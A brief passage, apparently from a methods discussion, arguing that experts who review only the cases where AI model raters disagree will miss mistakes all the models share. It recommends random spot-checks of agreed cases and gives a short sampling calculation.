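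If experts see only the arguments on which the models disagree, they will miss any mistake that every model makes, such as giving a high rating to a polished but faulty argument. Nakamura and colleagues also have people read a random sample of texts, including ones on which the models agree, and the same precaution would help with arguments. If the models shared a mistake on 5% of the arguments they agreed on, a random sample of 100 of those arguments would almost certainly include at least one such mistake, though the expert would still have to notice it.
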